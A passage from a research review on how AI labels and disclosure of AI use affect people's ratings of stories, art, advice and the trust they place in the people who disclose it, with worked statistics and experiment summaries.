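√(2 × 0.37 × 0.63/718) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 5. If the label cut sign-ups by the same 7% to 8% as likes on TikTok, the rate would drop from 37% by only about 2.8 points. Detecting that reliably would take roughly 4,600 readers for each version.

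Readers' beliefs about the picture made a much bigger difference. Those who thought it was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to ask for the newsletter and rated the site's quality lower, even when the picture was a real photograph. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive behaviour, but the experiment did not randomly assign those beliefs, and readers stated them after deciding about the newsletter. Readers who disliked the article may have been more likely to suspect that its picture was AI-generated.

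The paper also reports that AI images raised sign-ups by about ten points among readers who misjudged the picture's origin. In this group, readers who saw an AI image thought it was real, and readers who saw a photograph thought it was AI-generated. The difference therefore mostly reflects the same gap between people who trusted the picture and people who did not, rather than showing that undetected AI images attract readers.

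The researchers assigned the label at random, which allows a firmer test. They used the rise in suspicion it caused to estimate the effect of believing the picture was AI-generated, without relying on who happened to be suspicious. By that method, the belief lowered people's opinion of the site. The estimated effect on sign-ups was also negative, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### Is the penalty fading?

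Three of the four syntheses found some decline. Qin and colleagues tested publication year too, but their summary of the factors that made a difference does not include it. In the data from Zehnle and colleagues, the average penalty fell from −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 in studies from 2020 onwards. The decline depends on what researchers measured:

| Kind of response | 2015–2019 | 2020 onwards |
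|---|---|---|
| Judgements, such as how competent the AI is | −0.31 | 0.02 |
| Feelings | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| Behaviour | −0.32 | −0.19 |

By the 2020s, people no longer rated AI as less competent than humans, but they still felt worse about it and were less inclined to choose it. Their reluctance to choose it had fallen, but by so little that the change could be chance. Zehnle and colleagues describe aversion as approaching zero in recent years, though this is true only of the competence ratings.

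Newer studies may also differ from older ones in the tasks and systems they cover. Li and colleagues adjusted for many such differences and still found that acceptance rose by 0.02 standard deviations a year. At that pace, an average penalty of 0.15 would take seven or eight years to disappear. Gelbrich and colleagues found a decline in the penalty for chatbots and algorithms but no reliable decline for robots.

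Familiarity with AI may partly explain why the penalty varies, but the evidence is mixed. In the British news experiment, a short explanation of generative AI shrank the penalty, and in the sales experiment, experienced customers minded the chatbot less. But Qin and colleagues found stronger aversion in countries where more people use the internet and have a degree, which is hard to explain if exposure to technology is enough to remove it. The label experiments on creative writing, which ran until June 2024, also still showed a penalty after ChatGPT had become widely known.

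Public opinion seems less favourable to AI than these ratings, since surveys still tend to find more Americans negative than positive about it. This need not contradict the trend in the experiments, because the surveys cover AI in general, including its effects on jobs and safety, while the experiments measure reactions to one piece of advice or one service. Someone can think a chatbot writes well and worry more about AI for that reason.

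If the remaining penalty comes mostly from such feelings, better models won't remove it, and it could grow again if attitudes toward AI worsen. The syntheses don't include recent enough studies to test this. Researchers could test it by repeating one of the older experiments each year on a new sample, with the same text and label.

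## Why does identical work score lower, and is that a mistake?

An AI label can lower people's opinion of a piece because they think less effort went into it, find it less authentic, doubt its quality or want someone to hold responsible. Some of the gap may also come from extra credit for human makers rather than dislike of AI. Experiments give some support to each explanation, but none accounts for the whole penalty. Whether the penalty is a mistake depends on its cause. It is a mistake when people misjudge a picture in front of them, but it may not be when they make a sensible guess about what they can't see or want something that a person made.

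### Less effort

People tend to value things more when they think someone worked hard on them, which psychologists call the effort heuristic. An AI label removes much of that impression of effort. Readers in Todasco's fiction experiment thought an unlabelled story had taken about 75 minutes to write, roughly twelve times the estimate for the same story with an AI label.

The best test varies how hard the AI seems to work. In *Will people embrace AI art?* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues asked 60 students in China to rate 78 paintings. All were made by AI, but a third were labelled as the work of human artists, a third as the work of "ordinary" AI and a third as the work of an invented system called SuperPainter. The students read that a company had spent four years and 500 million yuan on SuperPainter and that it took 30 to 40 minutes over each picture. They ranked its effort above ordinary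 AI's and below a human's. Their ratings of creativity, beauty and delicacy followed the same order, although they did not like SuperPainter's pictures reliably more than ordinary AI's. When 62 other people rated the paintings without labels, the three sets scored about the same.

This is good evidence that the story behind a picture affects its score, but the story made SuperPainter sound better as well as slower. A cleaner test would change only the number of minutes.

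Todasco also found that readers who thought a story had taken longer to write enjoyed it more (a correlation of 0.29). If the time estimates had caused the enjoyment, the AI label should have cut enjoyment by about 1.0 point out of 7 for one of his two stories and about 0.6 for the other. Compared with the human label, it raised enjoyment of the first by 0.09 and lowered enjoyment of the second by 0.56. These figures are rough, because only about 40 people read each version, but they suggest that some readers enjoyed a story first and then concluded it must have taken a long time.

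### Less authenticity

In a thank-you note, the sender is partly reporting a feeling, so even a well-written note can seem fake if nobody had that feeling. *The AI-Authorship Effect* reports seven preregistered experiments on emotional marketing messages. People who believed an AI had written a message were less loyal to the company and less willing to recommend it. The New York Institute of Technology (NYIT) describes one scenario in which a salesman wrote that a customer's purchase had inspired him. People who thought an AI had drafted the note felt it violated their moral principles.

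The most useful of these experiments varied who signed the message. The harm was smaller when the AI signed it, which suggests that people object to a person passing off a machine's words as their own feelings. The harm was also smaller for factual messages and when an AI had only edited the text. In their creative-writing experiments, Raj and colleagues found no such reduction for AI-assisted stories, so readers may be stricter about fiction than about marketing.

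### Doubt about quality, and nobody to blame

Readers may also expect AI work to be poor, in which case the penalty should disappear where quality is easy to check. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 102 students, who rated 60 proposed uses for new materials, such as preserving flowers in clear resin. Some students saw no labels, and the rest saw half the ideas credited to AI and half to people. The labels made no significant difference to ratings of novelty or usefulness. The evidence for no effect was moderate for usefulness and weak for novelty. The result could also mean that few people care who came up with ideas of this kind.

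Praising the AI may not remove the bias against its work. When Haverals had language models choose between literary passages, the models picked the AI-written one 49.4% of the time without labels and 29.8% of the time with accurate labels. The bias was about as large when the label read "written by an award-winning AI". This is only indirect evidence about people, although the models may have learned the bias from text that people wrote.

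People taking advice may also want someone to share the blame if things go wrong. *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* examines this as a reason for preferring human advisers. In experiments by Longin and colleagues, summarised in Drewlo's *Who's to Blame?*, people held even basic AI assistants partly responsible for outcomes, so the preference can't come from a belief that machines bear no responsibility. But they gave active assistants more credit than blame, which would make it harder to shift blame onto an AI. A direct test would attach a named, accountable person to AI advice. The closest experiments had mixed results. Adding a dermatologist raised trust in a skin cancer app, but adding a physician did not raise trust in ChatGPT's replies on general health. Accountability is also unlikely to explain why people give lower scores to poems labelled as AI-written.

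### Liking humans or disliking AI

Zhang and Gosline (*Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, 2023) included an unlabelled group, which many label experiments lack, so they could tell whether a human label raises ratings or an AI label lowers them.

For one study, ten professional writers at a large consulting firm wrote short advertisements and campaign messages, such as an appeal to recycle. ChatGPT, running GPT-4, wrote its own versions, and the writers and ChatGPT each produced further versions after seeing the other's draft. Then 1,203 people rated the texts, each seeing work from only one of these four sources. A third of them were told nothing about the sources, a third knew the four possible sources but not which one had produced the texts they saw, and the rest knew which one had.

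| Who decided the final text | Satisfaction without any information (1–7) | Change when people knew the source |
|---|---|---|
| Professional alone | 4.93 | +0.09 |
| Professional, after seeing ChatGPT's draft | 4.95 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT alone | 5.29 | −0.05 |
| ChatGPT, after seeing a professional's draft | 5.23 | +0.08 |

When people knew who had written each text, ChatGPT's lead over professionals shrank from 0.36 points to about 0.22. Most of the change came from higher scores for the human texts, and only that increase was statistically significant. People who knew that a professional had written a text also said they would pay about 20% more to use it. Zhang and Gosline conclude that people favour humans and have no aversion to AI.

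The evidence for a human bonus is stronger than the evidence against an AI penalty. A change of −0.05 with a p-value of 0.35 implies a standard error of about 0.053 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.05. That interval includes an AI penalty as large as the human bonus.

The human bonus may also partly reflect respect for expertise, since people knew the writers came from a top consulting firm. Zhang and Gosline argue against this because the group who knew only that such professionals had written some of the texts gave no higher ratings. But those people couldn't tell which texts the professionals had written, so they had little reason to raise any particular text's score.

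Messages from doctors' offices show the opposite pattern. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, an AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.09 points out of 5 compared with no label (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.17), while a human label made no significant difference. This looks like mild aversion to AI.

One explanation fits both results. Patients probably assume that a person wrote an unlabelled message from their clinic, so they learn nothing new from a human label. A label crediting a top professional is informative to readers of an anonymous advertisement, who have no reason to assume one made it. If so, whether a gap looks like favouritism or aversion depends on what people assume about unlabelled work, and that assumption will change as AI writing becomes more common.

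### When every profile comes from AI

All of these causes should lower the score of any AI-made item, whatever surrounds it. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, found a case where that didn't happen. They showed people profiles of Airbnb hosts, all written by humans, and asked how trustworthy each host seemed, from 0 to 100.

In the first experiment, some people read that the hosts had written every profile, and others read that an AI system had. After the researchers removed careless answers, 389 people remained. The average trust score was 66.64 in both groups.

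In the second, people were told that AI had written some of the profiles, but not which ones. The more strongly they suspected a profile was AI-written, the less they trusted the host. For the more trustworthy profiles, each one-point increase in suspicion on a six-point scale went with a drop of about 2.5 points in trust. For the less trustworthy ones, the drop was 0.8.

The third experiment compared 15 profiles that earlier readers had found AI-like with 15 that seemed human. People who thought that hosts had written everything trusted the AI-like profiles slightly more, by 1.8 points. Among people who believed the set was mixed, the AI-like profiles lost ground against the human-like ones, compared with that starting point:

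| What people in the mixed sets saw | Loss for AI-like profiles (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No labels | 3.1 |
| Labels on every profile | 4.4 |
| No labels, but a question about who wrote each profile | 5.0 |

Jakesch and colleagues call this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*. Uncertainty about the author can't explain it, because the loss remained when labels removed that uncertainty. They favor the explanation that people use the source to judge a host only when sources differ.

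In the labelled group, the AI-like profiles scored about 2.4 points lower than in the all-human group, and the human-like profiles scored about 2.0 points higher. Neither difference is reliable alone, but the pattern suggests that a mixed set may produce both a penalty for AI and a bonus for humans.

Readers may also be making a sensible inference about the host. When the site writes every profile, they can't tell from the text how much any one host cares, but when only some hosts use AI, they might. One participant called hosts who used AI a bit lazy, "which makes me question what else they'll be lazy about." That judgement is about using AI, and people may judge a host differently for admitting it.

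The equal scores in the first experiment don't show that people would treat AI text like human text if AI text were everywhere. Each person saw only one kind of profile and may have scored each profile against the others in the set. Later experiments found a penalty even when people saw a single AI-labelled story or only one kind of medical reply, so the penalty can occur without a mix of AI and human work. A mix does seem to make the penalty larger, as the meta-analysis of 440 effects also found.

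### Three readings of "bias"

Researchers often call the label penalty a bias, but the word covers three different things.

Under the first explanation, people misjudge quality that they can observe. For example, a painting's colours are visible, so someone who finds them duller after reading the label "AI-generated" has misjudged the painting.

People can't fully observe the quality of a work, so they use what they know about its source. A reader can't check every fact in a health article or tell from one page whether a novel will hold together. Buyers do the same when two used cars look identical but one comes from a dealer with a bad record.

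The third explanation is that people value human origin in itself. A handwritten letter from a friend is worth more to the recipient than a perfect printed copy, and nobody considers that preference a mistake. People judge how a piece was made as well as what it says, so two pieces with the same words can differ in a way that matters to them.

### How sensible readers can score identical work differently

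The second reading can seem odd, because it implies that a reader can score two identical texts differently without making an error. A calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose readers score stories out of 10. From experience, they expect AI stories to average 4 and human stories to average 6. A reader finishes a story and gets an impression of 6, but first impressions are unreliable. The best estimate of the story's real quality combines the impression with the average for that kind of story:

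estimate = w × impression + (1 − w) × expected average

Here w is the weight on the reader's own impression. If both kinds of uncertainty follow bell curves,

w = V / (V + U)

where V is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of real quality among stories of that kind, and U is the variance of the error in the reader's impression. If the two are equal, w is 0.5. For the same story under each label, the estimates are

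AI label: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5

Human label: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6

The reader has no grudge against AI. AI stories that give an impression of 6 have an average real quality of 5, because many are weaker stories that happened to impress the reader. A score of 5 is therefore right on average, but too low for a story that deserves a 6.

The penalty in this model is (1 − w) × (6 − 4), so it shrinks as readers trust their own judgement more. A reader with a w of 0.9 would mark the AI story down by only 0.2. The penalty should be larger for qualities that are hard to see, where readers trust themselves less. This fits de Rooij's finding that AI labels hurt judgements of meaning and skill more than judgements of how a picture looks. The third reading predicts the same pattern, because a human maker matters most for meaning and skill. The model also implies that good and bad work should lose the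 same amount, but the more trustworthy Airbnb profiles lost about three times as much from suspicion as the less trustworthy ones.

This assumes the reader's expected averages are right. If AI stories actually average 6, the reader's method is still sound, but the penalty comes from a false belief.

### Is the low expectation accurate?

In many experiments, the AI's work isn't worse than the human work. People who didn't know the sources preferred ChatGPT's advertisements to the professionals', and Festor and colleagues' participants preferred GPT-4's advice to that of human writers. Van Hees (2023), in *Human Perception of Art in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, paired 50 lesser-known works by famous artists with 50 pictures in similar styles by OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2. When 127 people chose between them without labels, they tended to prefer the AI's pictures.

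But researchers choose their AI samples carefully, and the AI work people encounter elsewhere is often less carefully selected. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, studied 863 low-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Reviewers who suspected that AI had written a book complained more than other critical reviewers about shallow content (d = 0.90) and poor presentation (d = 0.78). Suspicion appeared in 35.1% of the critical reviews of books about generative AI (only 13 of 37 reviews) and in under 6% of those in every other category.

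Some of these readers had evidence, such as leftover chatbot responses or an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as shorthand for generic writing, so they already had a low opinion of the book when they called it that. The reviews aren't evidence of how good AI-written books are on average, because readers who didn't notice the AI had no reason to mention it. But they help explain why a regular buyer might come to expect little from a book with an AI label.

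### Evidence that would separate the readings

Three kinds of experiment could separate the readings, because each reading predicts a different pattern of results:

| Test | People misjudge visible quality | People infer hidden quality | People value human origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the work blind, then learn the source | Little drop, since they have already looked | Drop | Drop |
| Learn how good the AI's work usually is | Drop remains | Drop shrinks if the AI is good | Drop remains |
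| Use the AI's work many times | Hard to predict | Drop shrinks if the AI is good | Drop remains |

*Beauty Is Human* cites a 2026 study by Popescu and colleagues in which people rated an image without knowing its author, then marked it down after learning that AI had made it. The label came too late to affect how they first saw the image, which counts against the first reading. In *Detecting Metadata Conditioned Response Drift*, 92 people rated four AI images without labels and then with them, and ratings rose for the images labelled as human-made. That result may depend on which images got which label. In both studies, people also rated the same images twice, which may have encouraged them to change their answers.

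Brain recordings can also test the first reading. Mitrevska and colleagues found that any label, true or false, drew early attention to a face and led people to look at it in more, shorter glances. The labels did not change a later brain signal of emotional engagement. With 30 participants, this is weak evidence that labels don't affect emotional response. But an earlier study they review found that smiles lost most of their usual emotional effect when people believed the photograph was AI-generated.

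The strongest evidence on how information about past accuracy affects the penalty comes from the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues. The penalty shrank as the AI's performance improved, as the second reading predicts. But a penalty remained when the AI only matched the human, which may be because people prefer work made by humans or because they didn't believe the accuracy figures.

A track record can also backfire, as it did for the forecasting model in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla argue that a high but imperfect success rate draws attention to mistakes. They expected this to hurt algorithms most when people must justify their decisions to others.

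Players in the prisoner's dilemma experiment stayed prejudiced against bots over repeated rounds, which is hard to explain as sensible inference because experience should have corrected a wrong expectation. But the bots cooperated less when players distrusted them, so the low expectations partly came true.

Evidence on art is thinner. In *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025) showed some of their 470 American participants a picture credited to AI, others the same picture credited to an invented human artist and the rest no picture. The AI credit lowered appreciation. Seeing AI-credited art did not change people's views of AI, including whether they accepted it as an artist. But a single viewing is weak evidence of what happens after a year of using the tools. According to a Scientific American article on three experiments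 about knowledge and moral judgements of AI art, people learn moral resistance to it over time. If so, more familiarity could increase the penalty for art credited to AI.

### Evidence that people value human origin

According to *Beauty Is Human*, labelling art as AI-made reduced awe and perceived creativity most among people who think creativity is uniquely human. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* describes four experiments by Millet and colleagues in which people compared a picture labelled as AI-made with one labelled as human-made.

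Zhang and colleagues asked 120 students to choose between pairs of paintings, one credited to a company's artists and the other to AI. Half read that the company might buy the AI to help its artists, and half that it might buy it to replace them. Students who read about replacement chose the AI's paintings much less often (d = 1.26 for which one they preferred). The story could not have changed the paintings, but it may have made the students like AI art less. They also had reason to think that choosing the AI could lead to artists losing their jobs, and voting against it for that reason is not a mistake.

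The evidence from spending is less favourable to the third reading. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, the AI label had no clear effect on what readers would give up to finish a story. People may value a human author by only pennies for a short story by a stranger, though that value could be much larger for a love letter.

### When the penalty is a cost

The evidence fits the second and third readings better than the first, at least for finished texts and pictures, and this affects the downside of a labelling rule. Suppose the reader in the worked example has something else to do that is worth 5.5. Without a label or any other reason to suspect AI, the reader estimates the story at 6 and reads it. An AI label lowers the estimate to 5, so the reader skips the story.

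If the low expectation is accurate, such stories are worth 5 on average, and the label reduces the reader's overrating by 0.5 each time. If AI stories are as good as human ones, the story is worth 6, and the label makes the reader underrate it by 0.5. The same penalty can therefore help or harm the reader, depending on how good AI work is, and a helpful penalty can become harmful as models improve and expectations lag behind. Better information about quality would reduce the harm without hiding the source, and the wording of a label could supply some of that information.

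On the third reading, the drop mostly doesn't harm the reader. Someone who wants a story by a person and learns that AI wrote it has avoided something they didn't want. The AI developer loses a reader, but only one who would have stayed because of a false belief. The penalty is a plain loss only on the first reading, because there the label makes people enjoy or use good work less without giving them any true information about its quality.

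Much of the value of a comforting message may come from somebody having cared, so a person who feels less comforted by a chatbot's reply may be judging it correctly. But whether advice on quitting smoking works doesn't depend on who wrote it. If a smoker ignores good advice because it came from a chatbot, their health will suffer even if they sincerely prefer a human adviser.

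## Are people punished for admitting that they used AI?

People who admit that they used AI tend to lose trust and reputation, even when the work itself is identical. Those who keep quiet and are found out lose more. Most experiments compare people who admit using AI with people who said nothing and weren't suspected, so much of the loss is a penalty for using AI, which the admission reveals.

### Trust in the person who discloses

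*The Transparency Dilemma*, a 2025 paper by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, reports 13 experiments on this question with more than 5,000 people, according to AZ Big Media's *Researchers discover disclosing AI usage can backfire*. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its ads disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less when the designer did the same. These drops are about three times the 6.2% that Raj and colleagues found for creative writing, but the comparison is rough because percentage changes in a rating depend on where the scale starts.

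Delegating the work doesn't explain the loss of trust. In notes on Schilke and Reimann's paper, Glessmer (2025) reports that students trusted a teacher who used a teaching assistant more than one who used AI. Glessmer also quotes a finding that people trusted an AI agent working alone more than a human who disclosed using AI for the same task. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to confusion about who did what. The result fits the experiments on marketing messages, where an AI-written note did less harm when the AI signed it.

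AZ Big Media reports that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. According to EGADE's *I Use AI at Work*, calling AI "just a tool" did not prevent the loss.

Schilke and Reimann's explanation is legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job in the proper way. They tested this in more detail in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the rest saw only a spinning loading icon. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a 15% difference (d = 0.46). A randomly chosen person who hadn't seen the disclosure would trust the director more than a randomly chosen person who had about 63% of the time.

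The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for d is wide, from roughly 0.05 to 0.87, although a replication found the same pattern. People may also feel that a manager owes someone a little personal effort in a dismissal letter, so the penalty may be smaller for routine work.

People who saw the disclosure thought the director's way of working was less typical and the director himself less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann propose that people first sense something unusual, which then leads them to doubt his commitment and authenticity. They acknowledge that the experiment can't establish this order, because they measured all three opinions and manipulated none of them. Someone who disliked the director for any reason might have marked him down on every question.

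### Admission or use

People who don't disclose their AI use keep others' trust only while others assume that no AI was involved. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers trust AI-refined posts less even when they aren't told that AI was used. Two AI models refined six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020, using four different prompts. Each of 214 LinkedIn users then rated one original and three refined posts, all unlabelled. Refining a post had no detectable effect on how trustworthy or transparent it seemed.

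When the participants later guessed which posts AI had altered, they were right 49% of the time, and they tended to assume a human author when unsure. One prompt had the model add an idea that was not in the original. Readers rated the resulting posts as more trustworthy and transparent, although nobody had checked the added idea.

Someone who admits to using AI loses trust that a silent user keeps, because readers wrongly assume the silent user didn't use it. Whether this counts as punishing honesty depends on whom the honest user is compared with. They do worse than the silent user, but compared with someone who used no AI, they lose trust for using it, and a reader who disapproves of AI has learned something relevant.

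Some evidence suggests that people are punished for the admission itself, as well as for using AI. According to Dibia's summary of the 13 experiments, disclosure lowered trust whether or not people already suspected AI use. But disclosure still gives new information to people who only suspected it. A better test would tell everyone that a person had used AI and vary only whether that person had volunteered it.

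### Famous creators and unknown ones

A strong reputation might protect creators who admit to using AI, because audiences give famous people the benefit of the doubt, or it might increase the backlash, because famous creators have more of a reputation for originality to lose. Carnevale (2026), in *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they’ve collaborated with AI*, describes two experiments run with Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent to test which is true.

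In the first, everyone heard the same short piece of music, supposedly from a video game soundtrack. Some participants read that the film composer Hans Zimmer had written it, and others that a first-year music student had. Some in each group also read that the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology". The disclosure lowered opinions of both composers' reputation and competence, though people assumed that Zimmer had relied on AI less than the student had.

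The second experiment concerned an advertising employee with a strong reputation for creativity. In different versions, the employee admitted using AI for creative work, admitted using it only for administrative tasks such as scheduling, said they avoided AI on principle, or said nothing about it. Admitting to creative use harmed the employee's reputation, and admitting to only administrative use harmed it slightly less, according to FIU's *AI may boost productivity — but it can hurt a creator’s reputation* (2026). Participants were also less keen to work with a colleague who relied on AI.

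The employee gained nothing by saying they had avoided AI rather than not mentioning it. This suggests that people assume work is human-made unless told otherwise, as they seemed to with unlabelled messages from a doctor's office. If that assumption weakens, saying that work is human-made may become more valuable. Neither account gives effect sizes, so it isn't clear how much a creator loses by disclosing AI use, or whether the experiment could have detected a small benefit from denying it.

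People can also think less of an author for using AI even when they don't rate the work lower. McGuire's *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation* compared people who created something with an AI to people who did so with another person, in three experiments and a field survey. Ratings of the work did not reliably differ, but people judged those who had worked with AI more harshly and thought they had put in less effort. An experiment that records only ratings of the work would miss this penalty.

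### Colleagues and employers

Office workers face similar judgements. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. Employees expected others to see them as lazier, less competent and less diligent if they got help from AI than if they got it from another source. Observers did judge AI users more harshly on all three traits than employees who got other help or none. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, a poster by Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), had reported this earlier.

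The researchers then tested whether these opinions affect decisions. In a hiring task with real incentives, participants who did not use AI were less likely to hire AI users. This is stronger evidence than a rating because participants could lose something by choosing the worse candidate.

The penalty depended on the job. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* describes another experiment, in which some candidates regularly used AI and others used traditional tools such as Microsoft Office. People who didn't use AI themselves saw the AI users as lazier and a worse fit, especially for manual tasks. For digital tasks that clearly suited AI, the penalty disappeared, and people thought AI users were slightly better suited. Similarly, people accept AI advice more readily when they think a machine is good at the task.

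Frequent AI users were also less likely to call other users lazy. But Reimann told the University of Arizona that the loss of trust held "even with people who were very familiar with AI". Both can be true if experience reduces the penalty without removing it, or if people stop seeing AI use as lazy before they start trusting those who disclose it.

Schilke and Reimann's theory implies that the penalty should fade as AI use becomes typical, because nothing unusual would prompt people to doubt the user. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of coworkers whose performance AI has improved, similarly suggests that as the tools become standard, colleagues will infer less from who uses AI and respond more to what the work achieves. But widespread use alone may not be enough for that to happen. In a 2024 Adobe survey that Carnevale cites, about 83% of more than 2,500 creative professionals already used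 AI in their work. Audiences may still have thought AI use unusual, since many of those professionals do not mention it.

### Disclosing first or being exposed

In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann write that being exposed for using AI damages trust even more than disclosing it does. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues compared exposure and disclosure in a single experiment and also measured what people learned.

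In December 2024, researchers showed 1,500 Americans four health messages from the Instagram account of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. The messages covered antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, people had made all four. Of the five groups of participants, one saw a badge and caption saying that AI had generated the message, and another saw a badge and caption saying that AI had edited it. A third group saw a statement that the CDC had used no AI, and a fourth saw no mention of AI.

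The last group also saw no mention of AI at first. After the fourth message, they read that news reports had found the CDC using AI for messages like these and choosing not to disclose it. The main results, compared with people who had seen no disclosure, were:

| Outcome | AI label from the start | Exposure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the messages (7 points) | −0.18 | Rated before the exposure |
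| Trustworthiness of the CDC (7 points) | −0.01 (could be chance) | −0.51 |
| Odds of answering a factual question correctly | 17% lower | Answered before the exposure |

The label lowered message credibility by about 0.22 standard deviations, similar to the label penalties for advice and stories. Exposure lowered trust in the CDC by about 0.36 standard deviations. The label "edited by AI" did no better than "generated by AI", and denying AI use did not reliably improve on saying nothing.

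Long and colleagues describe the learning result as people retaining 17% less information, but this overstates it. Their model gives a coefficient of −0.19 on the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and

e^(−0.19) ≈ 0.83

so the odds fell by 17%. Participants got about 79% of the questions right on average. If people without a label got 80% right, their odds were 4 to 1. The label would reduce those odds to about 3.3 to 1, and the share of correct answers to

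3.3/4.3 ≈ 77%

That is a loss of about three percentage points, or a quarter of one question out of eight, which still matters for a health agency with a large audience. The badge itself probably didn't distract people, because those who saw a similar badge denying AI use learned as much as those who saw no badge. The label did not change how often people clicked for more information, but clicks were rare.

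The damage from exposure may be larger in this experiment than it would be elsewhere. Participants read that the CDC had deliberately kept quiet, which is worse than an oversight, and they rated the CDC soon afterward. Everyone in the group also learned of the concealment, whereas in real life it may never come out, so how a creator should weigh that risk depends heavily on the chance of discovery.

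Honest disclosure lowered trust in the professor, the designer and Hans Zimmer, but not in the CDC. One possible reason is that people can judge a national agency by its long record, whereas Schilke and Reimann mostly studied first impressions of strangers. Zimmer has a long record too, but his reputation rests on originality, which AI use calls into question, while the CDC's rests on accurate information. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has yet varied the kind of reputation at stake.

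A short notice may also do little harm in news. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, an experiment with 40 readers, trust and subscriptions fell after detailed disclosures of AI use but not after one-line disclosures. Both kinds led readers to check sources more often. An experiment this small could easily have missed a slight drop in trust or subscriptions after the one-line notice.

### Who pays more

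Admitting to using AI can hurt some people more than others. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had reviewers assess identical computer code and varied only whether the engineer had supposedly used AI. Reviewers rated the engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed the engineer had used AI, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Reviewers may have already doubted these engineers and taken AI use as confirmation. Whatever the reason, requiring every engineer to disclose AI use could widen existing gaps in how employers judge competence.

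A disclosure rule that isn't enforced can also penalise the people who obey it, because only those who admit to using AI lose trust. Schilke and Reimann therefore argue that mandatory disclosure needs firm enforcement, along with a campaign presenting AI use as a normal part of the job.

People who used no AI can be penalized too, if others wrongly suspect them. If 40% of writers on a site use AI and readers' suspicions are no better than random, 60% of the writers they suspect will not have used it. Joos and colleagues' participants were close to chance at detecting AI use. Regular users of language models can do much better, at least with non-fiction, according to research that Dibia cites.

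In Dibia's study of Amazon bestsellers, 4.4% of critical reviews accused the book of being written by AI. For gardening books, the figure was 5.7%. Some reviewers meant only that the writing was generic, so a named author can be accused whether or not AI wrote the book. The accusations may be hard to detect from a book's overall rating, since the most frequently accused book still had 4.1 stars.

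It isn't clear that a denial would help these authors. Denying AI use had no benefit over saying nothing in the experiments by Carnevale and by Long and colleagues, but the participants had little reason to suspect AI. An accused author might gain more from a denial, or might only draw attention to the accusation.

### Copyright cases

The penalty can extend to legal judgements. Lee and Moshirnia (2024), in *The AI Penalty*, asked people to decide a simulated lawsuit over a picture that allegedly copied someone else's. When told that the defendant's picture was AI-generated, participants were more likely to find that it infringed copyright and less likely to accept it as fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying. They also thought the picture had less artistic merit.

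Avery and Schuster, in *AI Artists on the Stand*, give figures for a similar experiment with 397 Americans. A company wanted images for an advertising campaign in the style of a painter called Jessica Cassatt. It got them from a freelance designer in one version of the story and from an AI image generator in the other. Cassatt then sued. Participants saw her painting and the disputed image, which was the same in both versions, and read that copyright does not protect an artist's style. They rated their agreement with several statements from 0 to 6:

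| Statement | Designer made it | AI made it |
|---|---|---|
| The two works are substantially similar | 2.60 | 3.32 |
| I would sue if I were the original artist | 2.50 | 3.36 |
| I would find infringement if I were on the jury | 2.35 | 3.20 |
| Using the image was a fair business practice | 2.91 | 2.05 |

The gap in the jury question is about 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move the average from leaning against infringement to leaning slightly towards it. Participants also chose harsher remedies when AI had made the image. Average damages were $7,719 instead of $5,931, though that difference could be due to chance. Avery and Schuster repeated the experiment with a small business, in case people were reacting to a large company's use of AI, and the gap in the jury question was almost the same.

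When asked only about appearance, participants rated the AI image as slightly more like Cassatt's painting (4.10 against 3.81), but the difference could be chance. They were much surer that using AI was unfair and took less effort. So they may have been punishing the company for taking a shortcut, even though the law they had read gave them no reason to.

These were individual answers to an online survey, whereas real jurors hear lawyers' arguments and deliberate together. But many disputes never reach a jury, and participants were also more willing to sue when AI had made the image. With a visible label, a rival artist would know about the AI before any lawsuit began.

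## Do labels protect people enough to justify what they cost?

An AI label helps most when AI origin is a good clue that something is false, as with a faked news photograph. It helps much less with claims whose truth doesn't depend on who or what produced them. In two experiments, people who saw labels were worse at telling true claims from false ones. Whether labels are worth using depends mainly on how much of the labelled material is false and how much harm results when people believe falsehoods.

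### What people expect from a label

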